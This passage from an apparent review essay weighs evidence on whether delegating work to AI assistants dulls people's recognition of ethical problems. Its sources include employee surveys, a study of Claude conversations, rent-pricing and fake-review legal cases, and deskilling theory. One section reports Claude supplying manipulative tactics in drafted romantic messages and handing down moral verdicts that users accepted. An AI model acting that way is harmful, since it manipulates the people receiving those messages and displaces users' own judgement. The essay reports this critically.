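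If the people who answer for complaints mention the trap more often even when everybody has seen every screen, then feeling responsible helps people notice it. If they mention it more often only when they can skip screens, then feeling responsible mainly makes them look at more screens. If people who think an assistant made the pages mention the trap as often as the others but feel less responsible for it, then using an assistant weakens their sense of obligation but not their moral awareness.

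Noticing a trap can itself make someone feel responsible, so it would not be enough to measure felt responsibility at the end and check whether it correlates with noticing. The experiment would also need about 360 people in each of its two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent in the share who mention the trap. Giroux's restaurant study had 128 people in total.

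## Surveys of employees and records of real use

Most of the experiments lasted minutes, and the researchers chose the task. Such experiments can't show whether people who use an AI assistant every day come to behave differently, or how often real users hand over a decision with an ethical side. Surveys of employees, records of conversations with an assistant and legal cases all cover real use, but none of them establishes what people would have done without the assistant. They are therefore better evidence of what happens than of why it happens.

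### AI use and moral relativism at work

Zhao, He and Guan (2026), in *The ethical costs of artificial intelligence*, argue that using AI at work pushes employees towards moral relativism, the belief that no single standard of right and wrong holds for everyone. They suggest that this belief makes employees more likely to misbehave at work and more lenient when others do. They found support for both predictions in two experiments and a three-wave survey, with employees from China and the United States. The effects were stronger among people with a low moral identity, whose self-image depends less on being a moral person.

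The misbehaviour is "workplace deviance", which usually means things like taking overlong breaks, padding expenses or being rude to colleagues. The claim is broader than anything tested in the die-roll experiments, where people cheated through the machine. According to this claim, an employee who uses a chatbot to draft reports becomes a little more willing to do wrong in other parts of her job, which she hasn't delegated.

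Relativism is only one possible link between the two. An employee who spends her day with an AI instead of colleagues may become lonely and care less about the workplace. Or she may resent a tool that could make her skills worthless. Either could lead her to take longer breaks without changing her views on right and wrong.

In *The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations*, He, Ni and colleagues similarly found that leaders who managed people and AI systems together became more relativist and behaved less ethically. The pattern was weaker among leaders with a high "need for cognitive closure", who like clear and definite answers. The researchers' own summary, the Journal of Management Studies' *Beyond Efficiency*, describes four studies in the United States and China, including experiments and a field survey in several waves.

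He and colleagues think this happens because leaders have to reconcile the standards of fairness and empathy they apply to people with the standards of efficiency and accuracy they apply to machines. One of their examples is a legal manager who gives routine clause extraction to an AI and complex cases to human experts. Moving between the two sets of standards may teach her that moral rules depend on context.

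However, managers weighed fairness against efficiency long before AI. A legal manager who sends routine contracts to a cheap outside firm and keeps the hard ones for her own staff makes much the same choice. To show that AI matters, researchers would need to compare leaders of teams that combine people and AI with leaders of all-human teams that are equally hard to manage. The two papers also share a theory and two researchers, Zhao and He, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

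A chain of causes can also have a small overall effect even when the evidence supports it, because the effects along it multiply. Suppose that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raises relativism by 0.2 standard deviations, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in relativism raises deviance by 0.3. These numbers are invented, but both effects would be fairly large for a workplace survey. Through this route, AI use would raise deviance by 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small a change to notice in an office.

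### Why relativism is not a lack of moral awareness

Someone can believe that right and wrong depend on the context and still notice every ethical problem she faces. A relativist manager might think of the four screens of offers, "some people would call this a trap", and keep them because every subscription company does the same. She has recognised the problem and judged it leniently. Another manager may be certain that deceiving customers is always wrong, but approve the same screens because it has never occurred to her that they deceive anyone.

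Relativism therefore belongs mainly to judgement, the second of Rest's components. So does leniency towards others, since people can only be lenient about conduct that someone has drawn to their attention. The explanation from He and colleagues even implies that leaders are thinking about ethics, because weighing fairness against efficiency requires having both in mind.

Relativism could still reduce awareness in the long run, because a person who thinks that hardly anything is really wrong has less reason to look for wrongdoing. But this is a further claim, and to test it researchers would have to record what relativists and others notice in the same piece of work.

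*Exploring the Influence of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Ethical Decision Making* (2024) comes slightly closer to measuring ethical awareness. In this survey of 417 public employees in China, motivation to serve the public, moral norms and "moral cognition" linked AI use to ethical decisions. The organisation's culture influenced how AI use was related to motivation to serve the public and to employees' ethics.

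The abstract doesn't state whether employees who used more AI made better or worse decisions, so we can't tell whether the study supports or contradicts Zhao and colleagues. Either result is plausible. An AI that handles paperwork might give a benefits officer more time for the people she is supposed to help, but if it also reads their letters for her, she might become less aware of why the work matters.

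### Who uses AI, and what they admit

If people who use AI a lot break more rules, AI may have changed them, or people who like shortcuts may have taken up AI sooner than others. The second possibility is a problem known as self-selection.

Kırcaburun and Özdemir (2026), in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, start from this second possibility. They surveyed 491 adults recruited online, with an average age of 44. In their model, people with antagonistic personalities (narcissistic, manipulative or callous) are more prone to moral disengagement, which leads them to use AI unethically, for example by passing off its work as their own, and eventually to use it compulsively. The survey answers broadly fitted this model.

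A model with some of the causal arrows reversed might also have fitted the data. Kırcaburun and Özdemir point out that much earlier research on problematic use of technology treated moral disengagement as a result of heavy use, whereas they treat it as a cause. They concede that correlations can't settle which direction is right. People answered all the survey questions at about the same time, so there is no way to tell from the data which came first.

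Surveys in several waves give better evidence about the direction of causation. If AI use in January predicts rule-breaking in March, the later rule-breaking can't have caused the earlier AI use. But a lasting trait, such as a taste for shortcuts, could have caused both. The most convincing survey would measure relativism and rule-breaking in every wave, then check whether people who start using AI change more than those who don't.

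Experiments avoid self-selection because researchers assign AI use at random, but they usually capture only a single brief use. Zhao and colleagues combined experiments with a survey over time, which provides stronger evidence than either method alone and makes self-selection less likely to be the whole explanation.

Relying on self-reports is another problem. Kırcaburun and Özdemir asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "I tend to manipulate others to get my way". Some manipulative people won't admit to this, and those who do may also be more willing to admit misusing AI. That would make manipulativeness and AI misuse seem related even if the only link were people's willingness to admit to them.

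Self-report hardly works for measuring moral awareness, because people can't report a problem they haven't noticed. Chen (2026) addresses this difficulty in *Construct Clarification and Scale Development of AI Unethical Behavior Intentions*, a master's thesis from Taiwan. Chen observes that AI may amplify bad intentions people already have, but may also lead them to act unethically without realising it. The thesis develops a questionnaire to measure people's intentions to behave unethically with AI at work.

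It is right to distinguish people who know an act is wrong from people who don't, but a questionnaire can only approximate this distinction. Researchers can describe an act without calling it wrong and ask respondents whether they would do it. As with planted flaws, though, people who say yes may simply disagree that the act is wrong.

### What advertising staff know and what they do

In *When AI speeds up advertising, ethical thinking can slow down*, Lim, Kim and Cooley used a mix of methods to study advertising and marketing staff. Most practitioners could readily name familiar issues such as privacy, bias and intellectual property, and the researchers conclude that a lack of awareness is not the problem. Instead, staff often put off ethical reasoning and implicitly left responsibility to the tool, the client or senior leadership, which reduced ethics to avoiding legal risk.

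This appears to support moral disengagement over ethical fading. An employee who thinks the client will answer for an advertisement has displaced responsibility in Bandura's sense, though to people above or alongside them and not only to the AI.

But the conclusion about awareness is too strong. Lim and colleagues also report that staff found it hard to translate abstract concepts into decisions about real work, especially under pressure. In Rest's model, that translation is a large part of awareness. Someone who lists "bias" as a risk of AI has learned the vocabulary, but if she doesn't see bias in the twelve images of smiling young white people she has just generated, she has failed to recognise an ethical problem. A study that is openly about ethics also reminds people to think about ethics, as Jordan warned about tests of moral sensitivity.

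Lim and colleagues' account of speed is more useful for understanding fading. AI lets teams produce polished mock-ups quickly, and they argue that this can make shortcuts seem normal and displace human input that slower work would have made visible. A designer who gets a finished advertisement in two minutes has fewer chances to wonder who might object to it than one who spends two days making it, unless somebody sets aside time for that.

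### Decisions that people hand to Claude

Records of conversations contain what people typed, so they don't rely on self-report. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. This gave the team access that outsiders rarely get, but also an interest in the result.

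They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. The last two are the most relevant to delegation. A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Severity | Value judgements | Rate | Actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
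| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 | The user asks for direction on minor decisions, such as whether to send a message now | About 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person | About 1 in 210 | The user regularly hands over significant single decisions | About 1 in 113 |
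| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | About 1 in 2,100 | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

The whole sample contains roughly 700 conversations with severe outsourcing of value judgements and 250 with severe outsourcing of actions. Moderate cases are more common. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements and 13,172 with the same potential for distorted actions.

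The rates are less precise than they look. In a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The figure is therefore weak evidence that the model can separate moderate cases from severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

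The rate of potential distortion varied widely by topic. Between 8 and 10 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions. According to Anthropic, the share was about 1.2 per cent for business and finance and close to zero for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

People at work may hand over ethical choices more often than those low rates suggest, because the researchers filtered out conversations that seemed purely technical before rating the rest. If a developer's coding agent decides to keep customers' records for ten years, her conversation would probably never be rated, since she asked for no moral judgement and the setting looks technical. The filter also removed users who showed malicious intent, and so excluded people who knew they were asking for something harmful.

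Most importantly, Sharma and colleagues measured whether users' judgements and actions reflect their own values, not whether they are ethical. If the manager sincerely believes that customers should read what is on the screen, her four screens of offers match her values and would raise no concern under this standard, which doesn't consider her customers' interests. The researchers suggest that future work should study how people might disempower others through AI.

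### What these conversations reveal about awareness

In the conversations about value judgements, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and "who is right?" Claude often answered with a verdict, calling a partner "toxic" or dividing the blame by percentages, and users seldom disagreed. These users may have given up too much of their own judgement, but they had recognised the ethical question, since they raised it themselves. Krügel's participants likewise saw a dilemma and let ChatGPT settle it.

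The conversations about actions are closer to the manager's case. In the most common pattern, users asked what to say to a partner, a relative or an employer, and Claude wrote a complete script. In one group of conversations about romance, it also told users how long to wait before replying and supplied manipulative tactics. Users typically accepted the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one.

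These users had a goal, such as winning somebody over, and the assistant chose a method that was unfair to the other person. The same thing happens to the manager's customers. The main difference is that the manager may never open the pages, whereas these users read each message before sending it, so if they failed to notice the manipulation, they missed it in text they had read.

The records can't show whether users failed to notice the manipulation. A user who replies "perfect" may have missed it, or seen it and liked it. Also, to protect users' privacy, a language model wrote the descriptions of these groups as summaries, and Sharma and colleagues found that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

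About 0.018 per cent of conversations, or roughly 270 in the sample, contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. People had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then expressed regret in comments such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". One user who wrote "you made me do stupid things" was displacing responsibility onto a machine, almost exactly as Bandura's theory would predict.

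This regret may reflect how badly the messages turned out rather than a late recognition that they were unfair to the people who received them. Many of the messages had led to rejection, blocking or worse arguments. The figures also leave out people who realised their mistake elsewhere and never told Claude.

The study also has no comparison with life before chatbots. People have long asked friends whether they were in the wrong, or for help writing break-up messages, and some friends are more partisan than a chatbot. The records show how often people ask Claude for this kind of help, but not whether they would have thought harder if they had asked someone else.

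### How users rated the conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

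The ratings were different when there were signs that the potential had become real. Conversations in which users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values received fewer thumbs-up than average. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, however, still rated their conversations favourably.

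These ratings give companies reason to be cautious about judging an assistant by how much people like it, but they are weaker evidence of what users notice. A thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, and the user may only have thought the script was well written. A man who asks for a message to make his former girlfriend feel guilty could approve of a clever one because he understands what it does. People who rate conversations also differ from those who don't.

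The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose over the year, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters with Claude. Or complaints may have become rarer as the models made fewer basic mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total. About 60 per cent of the conversations in the main sample were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken it, so today's rates could be higher or lower.

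Researchers could use records like these to study moral awareness more directly. They could look for conversations in which a user sets a neutral business goal and the assistant produces something with a clear ethical flaw, such as an invented customer review, and count how many users object before the assistant mentions the problem. Some users who don't object will have fixed the flaw after copying the text, so the count would underestimate awareness. But it would cover real work with real customers, unlike the study of the imaginary shoe shop.

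### Rents and reviews

Legal cases provide some of the most detailed accounts of how people use software that makes choices for them. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to their complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. The government argued that this let landlords avoid competing with one another.

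A landlord who uses rent-pricing software asks it for a profitable rent, not for an agreement with her competitors. Likewise, the shopkeeper whose pricing algorithm settles on the same high price as a rival's did not ask for an agreement. An employee in a leasing office who sees only a recommended rent each morning may have no idea where it comes from.

But at least one customer recognized the problem while using the software. The complaint quotes a landlord who liked the product because it drew on other subscribers' private data, and who called this "classic price fixing". In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement, subject to court approval, that would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

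The second case is Rytr, an AI writing assistant that Köbis and colleagues cite as a real example of vague instructions leading to specific lies. Rytr began offering a feature for customer reviews and testimonials in April 2021. In its analysis of a proposed settlement, the FTC alleged that the reviews would almost certainly be false for the users who copied and published them. One sample review in the FTC's complaint praises a roofing company that the reviewer has supposedly used for over two years, and compares it with many other roofers.

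Whether a user knew the review was false would depend on her own history. A real customer of six months who wanted a quick way to thank her roofers might post that review without noticing that "two years" was wrong. She would have meant to be honest, though the tool had written a false statement for her. Someone who had never hired a roofer would almost certainly notice that the review was false.

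The heaviest users look more like the second kind. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. Even if they had started on the day the feature appeared, that is about eight a day until the FTC published its complaint in September 2024, far more than a real customer would have reason to write. These subscribers almost certainly knew that the reviews didn't describe their own experience, although they may not have posted all of them.

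The case no longer stands as a finding against Rytr. In December 2024 the FTC approved an order, which Rytr had agreed to, banning the company from offering a service for generating reviews. The agency withdrew the order a year later, under new leadership, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on 22 December. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites a White House plan to remove burdens on AI innovation. It also concludes that the facts in the original complaint didn't amount to a violation of the law, since the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews or used them to deceive. The tool also had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to correct.

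The first set of commissioners thought the tool was likely to harm consumers, and the second set thought nobody had shown that it was. The reversal did not depend on new evidence about users, and neither set needed to find out whether any user had noticed that a review was false.

Legal documents are a poor source of evidence on whether people have stopped recognizing ethical problems, because people who never noticed a problem don't write messages about it. Investigators look for messages that show someone knew, such as a joke about the problem, so people who knew are likely to be overrepresented in complaints. The Amazon employees who discussed their "shady" subscription business are an example. Defendants also benefit from claiming ignorance, which makes those who say they didn't know hard to believe even when they are telling the truth.

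Court cases also lack a comparison. Landlords fixed rents and businesses faked reviews long before software helped them do it. To learn whether the software made the wrong harder to see, we would need to know what the same landlord would have thought about phoning a competitor to agree on a rent. Most landlords would probably sense that such a call was improper, and fewer would feel the same about accepting a rent suggested by software. That is a good reason to suspect that the software matters, but it rests on a hypothetical call rather than evidence from the court records.

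## Arguments and models about long-term loss of ethical skill

Erosion would mean that people who delegate get worse at recognizing ethical problems over time. Most of the experiments lasted minutes, so they could not have detected such a decline. A manager who misses the trap in one set of cancellation pages may just have been busy that day. If she had undergone moral deskilling, she would also miss a trap that a colleague had built by hand, even in a week when she wasn't using an assistant.

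### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, borrowed the word "deskilling" from sociologists, who used it for the loss of craft skills when factories brought in automatic machine tools. She was writing about soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons, but her argument could apply to any work that involves ethical choices:

1. Seeing what a situation morally calls for is a skill.
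2. People acquire this skill through repeated practice, with good examples to follow and correction when they go wrong.
3. When machines take over the decisions, people lose the practice.
4. They therefore lose the skill, or never acquire it.

Honesty is one of her examples. People become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from someone already honest, and in time they learn whom to tell, when and how. Aristotle used the term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the judgement that guides these choices. It lets a person see quickly what a new situation requires without working through a set of rules.

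Vallor argues that moral skill is necessary for virtue but doesn't guarantee it, because someone can know what is right and still not do it. Her claim about moral deskilling therefore concerns awareness and judgement, the first two parts of Rest's model, more than motivation. Vallor gives no measurements of soldiers' moral skills before and after automation. She calls it "an empirical question" whether a technology deskills people, and notes that computers have also freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding tasks.

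### Is noticing a skill?

The first step, that moral judgement takes experience, is fairly secure. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for a project led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, acknowledges that people might learn moral judgement by study alone. But Lazar's team expects to argue that judgement also takes sensitivity to morally relevant details, which people are unlikely to have without experience. The advertising staff in Lim's study could name bias and privacy as issues but struggled to apply these ideas to real work, which fits this view.

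Noticing ethical problems is also a broad skill. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts the loss of a narrow skill, such as fast mental arithmetic, with a loss across reasoning, writing and judgement together. The manager has to read carefully and imagine being a customer to spot the trap in the cancellation pages. An assistant that does much of her reading and writing could weaken both abilities, even if she never asks it about ethics. But she also uses these abilities with her family and friends, so she may still get plenty of practice outside work.

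### Does the practice have to come from the job?

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against the assumption that soldiers can learn military virtue only in war. If that were true, most soldiers would have seen too little fighting to develop any, and civilians would be in no position to judge what their armies do. Hovd holds that a moderately virtuous person already has most of what she needs to recognise right and wrong in a new setting, and mainly has to learn what is going on there.

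Hovd's example, which Vallor also uses, is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who came upon US soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai on 16 March 1968. Thompson landed between the troops and the fleeing villagers. He had grown up in a family that denounced racism in the American South, and had been active in his church and the Boy Scouts, so his moral perception probably didn't come mainly from combat.

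However, a massacre is hard to overlook, while even a developer who is careful with other people's secrets can miss a ten-year retention period in a line of code. Hovd accepts that people may need new practical skills before they can apply their character to a new situation. Delegating technical work may erode such skills, so that the developer cares about privacy as much as ever but no longer knows where in the code to look for privacy problems.

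Practice doesn't always improve ethical perception, either. The Ford recall coordinator lay awake thinking about human life when he started his job, but grew dispassionate over time. Vallor herself writes that experts need chances to learn from their mistakes and correction from people who already have the skill. A manager who designs cancellation pages by hand may get neither, because she watches the cancellation figure and never hears from customers who gave up trying to cancel. Years of this might mainly teach her how to keep people subscribed, in which case she would lose little ethical skill by delegating the work to an assistant.

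Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individual character. For example, a company that used to discuss new pages in a meeting might drop the meeting once an AI assistant can produce them in ten minutes. If someone from customer support used to object at those meetings, the company would catch fewer problems, even though each employee is as perceptive as before.

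### Does delegation remove the practice?

People who delegate still have to choose goals and review results, so some of their practice may shift from doing the work to reviewing it. Vallor argues that supervising takes a much narrower set of skills than deciding. In her military examples, supervisors may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or may have to watch dozens of drones at once. A manager reviewing the work of AI agents can spend all afternoon on four screens, so Vallor's objection applies to her only if the agents produce work faster than she can read it.

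Vallor also argues that people can't become expert supervisors without having made the same or similar decisions themselves. Many of today's managers first did the work by hand, but their successors may not have. Still, restaurant critics can learn to judge food without having run a kitchen. Reviewing may be enough practice if reviewers find out what they missed. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment caught more hidden faults after seeing their earlier results.

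Delegation could also free people's attention for ethical questions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe judgement as a finite resource. On this view, a manager who no longer has to think about button sizes has more judgement left to consider whether the whole design is fair. In a domestic example from Lazar's team, parents whose robots order the groceries and cook the meals can be more involved with their children.

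At work, this depends largely on who gets the time the assistant saves. If it saves the manager two days a week and her employer gives her three more projects, she will have less attention for each. Wood and Rebera also assume that the people using AI have well-developed character and judgement, which moral deskilling would put in doubt. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor suggests that although automation eventually led to richer kinds of work for people in the past, it may no longer do so, because machine expertise will look like a convenient substitute for their own.

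Lazar's team describes a second route to deskilling. People tend to defer to automated systems, which often give a verdict without reasons. If a high court announced only who had won, lawyers would learn to predict its rulings and stop analysing the arguments behind them. Current assistants readily give reasons, which should help, but many users may not examine them. In Krügel's experiment, people followed a chatbot's moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons.

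### Managers' practical wisdom

*A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues, applies the idea of practical wisdom to managers. According to a summary by the University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, managers develop this wisdom through experience, reflection and dealing with people. Under intense time pressure, they may use AI as a shortcut and stop asking questions or seeking other views. The researchers call the gradual loss that follows "epistemic de-skilling".

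They also describe the reverse, "epistemic up-skilling", which they expect when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. AI systems often explain their answers badly, so an accountable manager has to work out the missing reasons herself.

The paper appears in the *Academy of Management Review*, a journal of theory, and the university's summary includes no data about managers. Lazar's team wants AI systems to give reasons so that people keep up their moral knowledge, whereas Lindebaum and colleagues expect people to think harder when the reasons are incomplete. Researchers could test these ideas by giving accountable managers the same recommendation with full reasons, partial reasons or none, then comparing which ethical problems they notice in a later case without AI.

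### Digital nudges

A nudge steers people's choices without removing any option, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. In *Beyond the Brave New Nudge*, Friedland, Myrseth and Balkin (2023) argue that people become ethically competent by reflecting, and that heavy use of nudges, which often rely on quick reactions, can keep them from developing that competence. Their argument also covers small financial incentives and social pressure, which are not nudges in the strict sense.

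The evidence for these arguments comes from other researchers' studies. In Israel, daycare centres began fining parents who came at least ten minutes late, and late pickups nearly doubled. In a Swedish study of 27 million recycling decisions, participation fell as payments rose. Countries that presume consent to organ donation after death had far more registered donors but two thirds fewer living donors, with no significant difference in the total.

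These studies measured behaviour and did not test whether people could recognise an ethical problem. The daycare study comes closest to showing lasting harm, because parents kept arriving late after the centres dropped the fine. But a parent who thinks "I've paid for this" still knows that a teacher is waiting. The fine seems to have weakened the obligation to arrive on time while leaving parents aware of it.

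*The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024), by the same three researchers, extends the argument to AI assistants. In their hypothetical example, an assistant offers customer service staff bonus points for keeping a five-star rating, and the rating eventually replaces good service as the aim. The introduction states that "research shows" nudged employees may lose some ethical competency. That research appears to be the researchers' own theoretical work on nudging, so "research shows" overstates the evidence.

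*Curbing Unethical Behavior at Work* (Decrinis, 2025) explores the opposite possibility, that nudges at work can reduce ethical blind spots. Both arguments could be right, since a nudge might help employees now but leave them dependent on it later. To find out, researchers would have to remove the nudges and see which ethical problems employees still notice.

### How little researchers have measured

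In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (March 2026), Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon describe the literature on moral deskilling as "dominated by conceptual and narrative reviews". They mention one classroom study with a modest result. Of the 937 papers they collected, 584 were empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and those 21 relied heavily on self-reports.

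Žnidarič and colleagues looked only for harm, so their review can't show whether digital technology does more harm than good. But if there were many measurements of moral deskilling, a search for harm should have found some. They stopped searching for starting papers in August 2025, so the review probably misses some recent work.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and the effect was larger two weeks later. This is some evidence that AI can have lasting moral effects, although the sample was small. However, the study measured changes in people's judgements rather than loss of skill, and the researchers presented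 the scenarios, so participants didn't have to notice ethical problems themselves.

### The question about coding agents

Cheong and colleagues ask whether relying on coding agents changes developers' ability or willingness to recognise ethical issues, which is still an open question. Their examples include decisions about data retention, accessibility and whether to log personal data. They want to know when developers stop noticing such decisions, and when the agent should ask instead of deciding. The philosophy papers they quote are about negotiation chatbots, AI companions and research agents, not coding agents.

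Suppose an agent builds a login page. Its code keeps the records of closed accounts for ten years, logs the email address from every failed login, and includes a button that screen readers announce only as "button". To catch all three problems, a developer has to know what the retention setting means, who can read the logs, and what the page is like for someone who can't see it.

If she loses the ability to notice these problems, she will miss them wherever they appear. She might instead lose only the willingness to look for them, perhaps because she assumes the agent has dealt with them. Her boss could tell the difference by asking her to review code that a colleague wrote by hand. If she catches the email address there but not in the agent's code, she still has the skill but has stopped using it on the agent's work.

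A developer can lose the skill of noticing ethical problems only if she once had it. Long before coding agents existed, developers built plenty of web pages that blind people couldn't use. So if developers who use agents rarely noticed such problems, that would not show that they had lost the skill.

### A model in which cooperative people become rarer

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who meet in random pairs and act through AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma. It does not model moral deskilling, though its title sounds like a description of it. In the paper's numerical example, each person earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

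Some people are selfish and care only about their earnings. The rest are "conditional cooperators", who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both cooperate. This brings the value of mutual cooperation to 6 for them, more than the 5 they could get by exploiting someone, but they don't want to cooperate with a defector. Nobody can see which type the other person is.

Suppose there is no AI and a share *x* of people are conditional cooperators. If they all cooperate, each can expect a payoff of 6*x* from cooperating and 5*x* + (1 − *x*) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if *x* is at least one half. Below that, everyone defects and earns 1.

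Ao and Wu then let each player choose between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one that can cooperate or defect. Each player sees the other's choice of AI before acting, so a conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it is safe to cooperate. The first player to adopt the moral AI can expect a payoff of 6*x*, compared with 1 from defecting along with everyone else, so it is worth adopting when *x* exceeds one sixth.

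If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, Ao and Wu's formula implies that 60 per cent of them use the moral AI. Average earnings are then as follows.

| Type of person | AI chosen | Share of population | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Unconstrained | 66.7% | 1.80 |
| Conditional cooperator | Unconstrained | 13.3% | 1.40 |
| Conditional cooperator | Moral | 20.0% | 1.00 |

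No type of person earns less than they would without AI, but selfish people gain most, because they can exploit anyone whose AI has to cooperate. In the model, types that earn more are assumed to become more common. Conditional cooperators therefore decline from a third of the population towards a sixth. At a sixth, nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, all types would have earned the same, so conditional cooperators would have remained a third of the population.

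The result depends partly on people having to deal with anyone they meet. When Ao and Wu change the model to let people refuse, one possible outcome is that everybody adopts the moral AI and would turn away anyone who didn't, so conditional cooperators no longer decline. Other outcomes still favour selfish people. Companies and customers can often refuse to deal with each other, so the basic model may be too pessimistic about markets.

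In this model, only the mix of people changes, and nobody becomes less perceptive. Everyone understands the payoffs, and a selfish person knows exactly what the other player loses. Each person's preferences also stay fixed during an interaction, and Ao and Wu explicitly distinguish the change they model from a "within-person erosion of moral preferences". A manager could notice every ethical problem throughout her career, and the model would still predict that people who share her preferences become rarer. The model is therefore no evidence that using an assistant would make her less aware of ethical problems.

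### A trial that could decide

Medicine offers precedents for a long trial of moral deskilling. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a prospective trial of learning and deskilling among doctors who use AI in colonoscopies, and work on "never-skilling" in medical education, which means failing to acquire a skill because AI was there from the start. A trial of moral deskilling should include beginners because they too may never acquire the skill.

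Researchers could recruit 240 people in their first years of working in software or web design and randomly assign them to three groups. For a year, whenever work affected customers' data or choices, the first group would do it themselves, the second would brief a human colleague to do it, and the third would brief an AI agent. Everyone could use AI freely for other work, which would make it easier for companies to take part.

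At the start, after six months and after a year, participants would review 24 unfamiliar pages or pieces of code without an assistant. Half would contain a planted problem, such as a hidden cancellation link or email addresses in a log. Before anyone mentioned ethics, participants would write down what they would change and why. At the end, they would rate how harmful each planted problem was, so that researchers could tell who had missed a problem and who had seen no harm in it. Each round would need new material of equal difficulty.

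The main outcome would combine the share of planted problems that people notice, H, with the share of harmless items in which they report a problem, F. A standard measure of how well people tell the two apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Invented results show why both shares matter.

| Result | H | F | d′ | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
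| At the start | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | Starting point |
| After a year, first possibility | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | Less able to recognise problems |
| After a year, second possibility | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | About as able, but slower to raise a concern |

Counting the problems users notice would not show whether they had become less able to recognize ethical problems or less willing to act on them. The trial could separate ability from willingness to report problems in a test by using d′, which measures how well people distinguish cases with a problem from cases without one. However, holding back in a test isn't quite the same as ignoring a problem at work.

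By a rough calculation, 80 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups in how much H changes. This assumes that people notice about half of the planted problems and that their true changes in H vary by about ten points. The researchers would need more people if many dropped out or used an agent when they were supposed to work by hand.

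After the final test, everyone would do the work themselves for a month and then take the test again. If the scores of those who had delegated recovered, they had only been out of practice. If people who briefed a colleague declined as much as people who briefed an agent, the problem would come from delegation in general rather than from AI.

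## Tests of ways to keep ethical questions in view

A company that wants its managers to notice the trap in a set of cancellation pages could have them sign a code of conduct, train them, slow them down before they click "approve", or give them an assistant that points out the trap. Experiments on these remedies also provide evidence about why managers approve such pages, because a prompt should help those who overlooked the trap more than those who had a reason to ignore it. But most of the experiments recorded only what people did or only what they noticed, not both.

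### Pledges and moral reminders

One popular remedy was to have people sign forms at the top instead of the bottom. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people cheated less when they signed a statement of honesty before filling in a form than when they signed it afterward. They ran two small laboratory experiments and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers. They proposed that signing first brought ethics to mind before people had a chance to cheat. Governments in several countries tried to apply the finding.

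*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes five new studies in which the position of the signature made no difference to dishonesty. The original team then helped to repeat its own first experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101, and again found no effect. The researchers also noticed that the two groups' mileage readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

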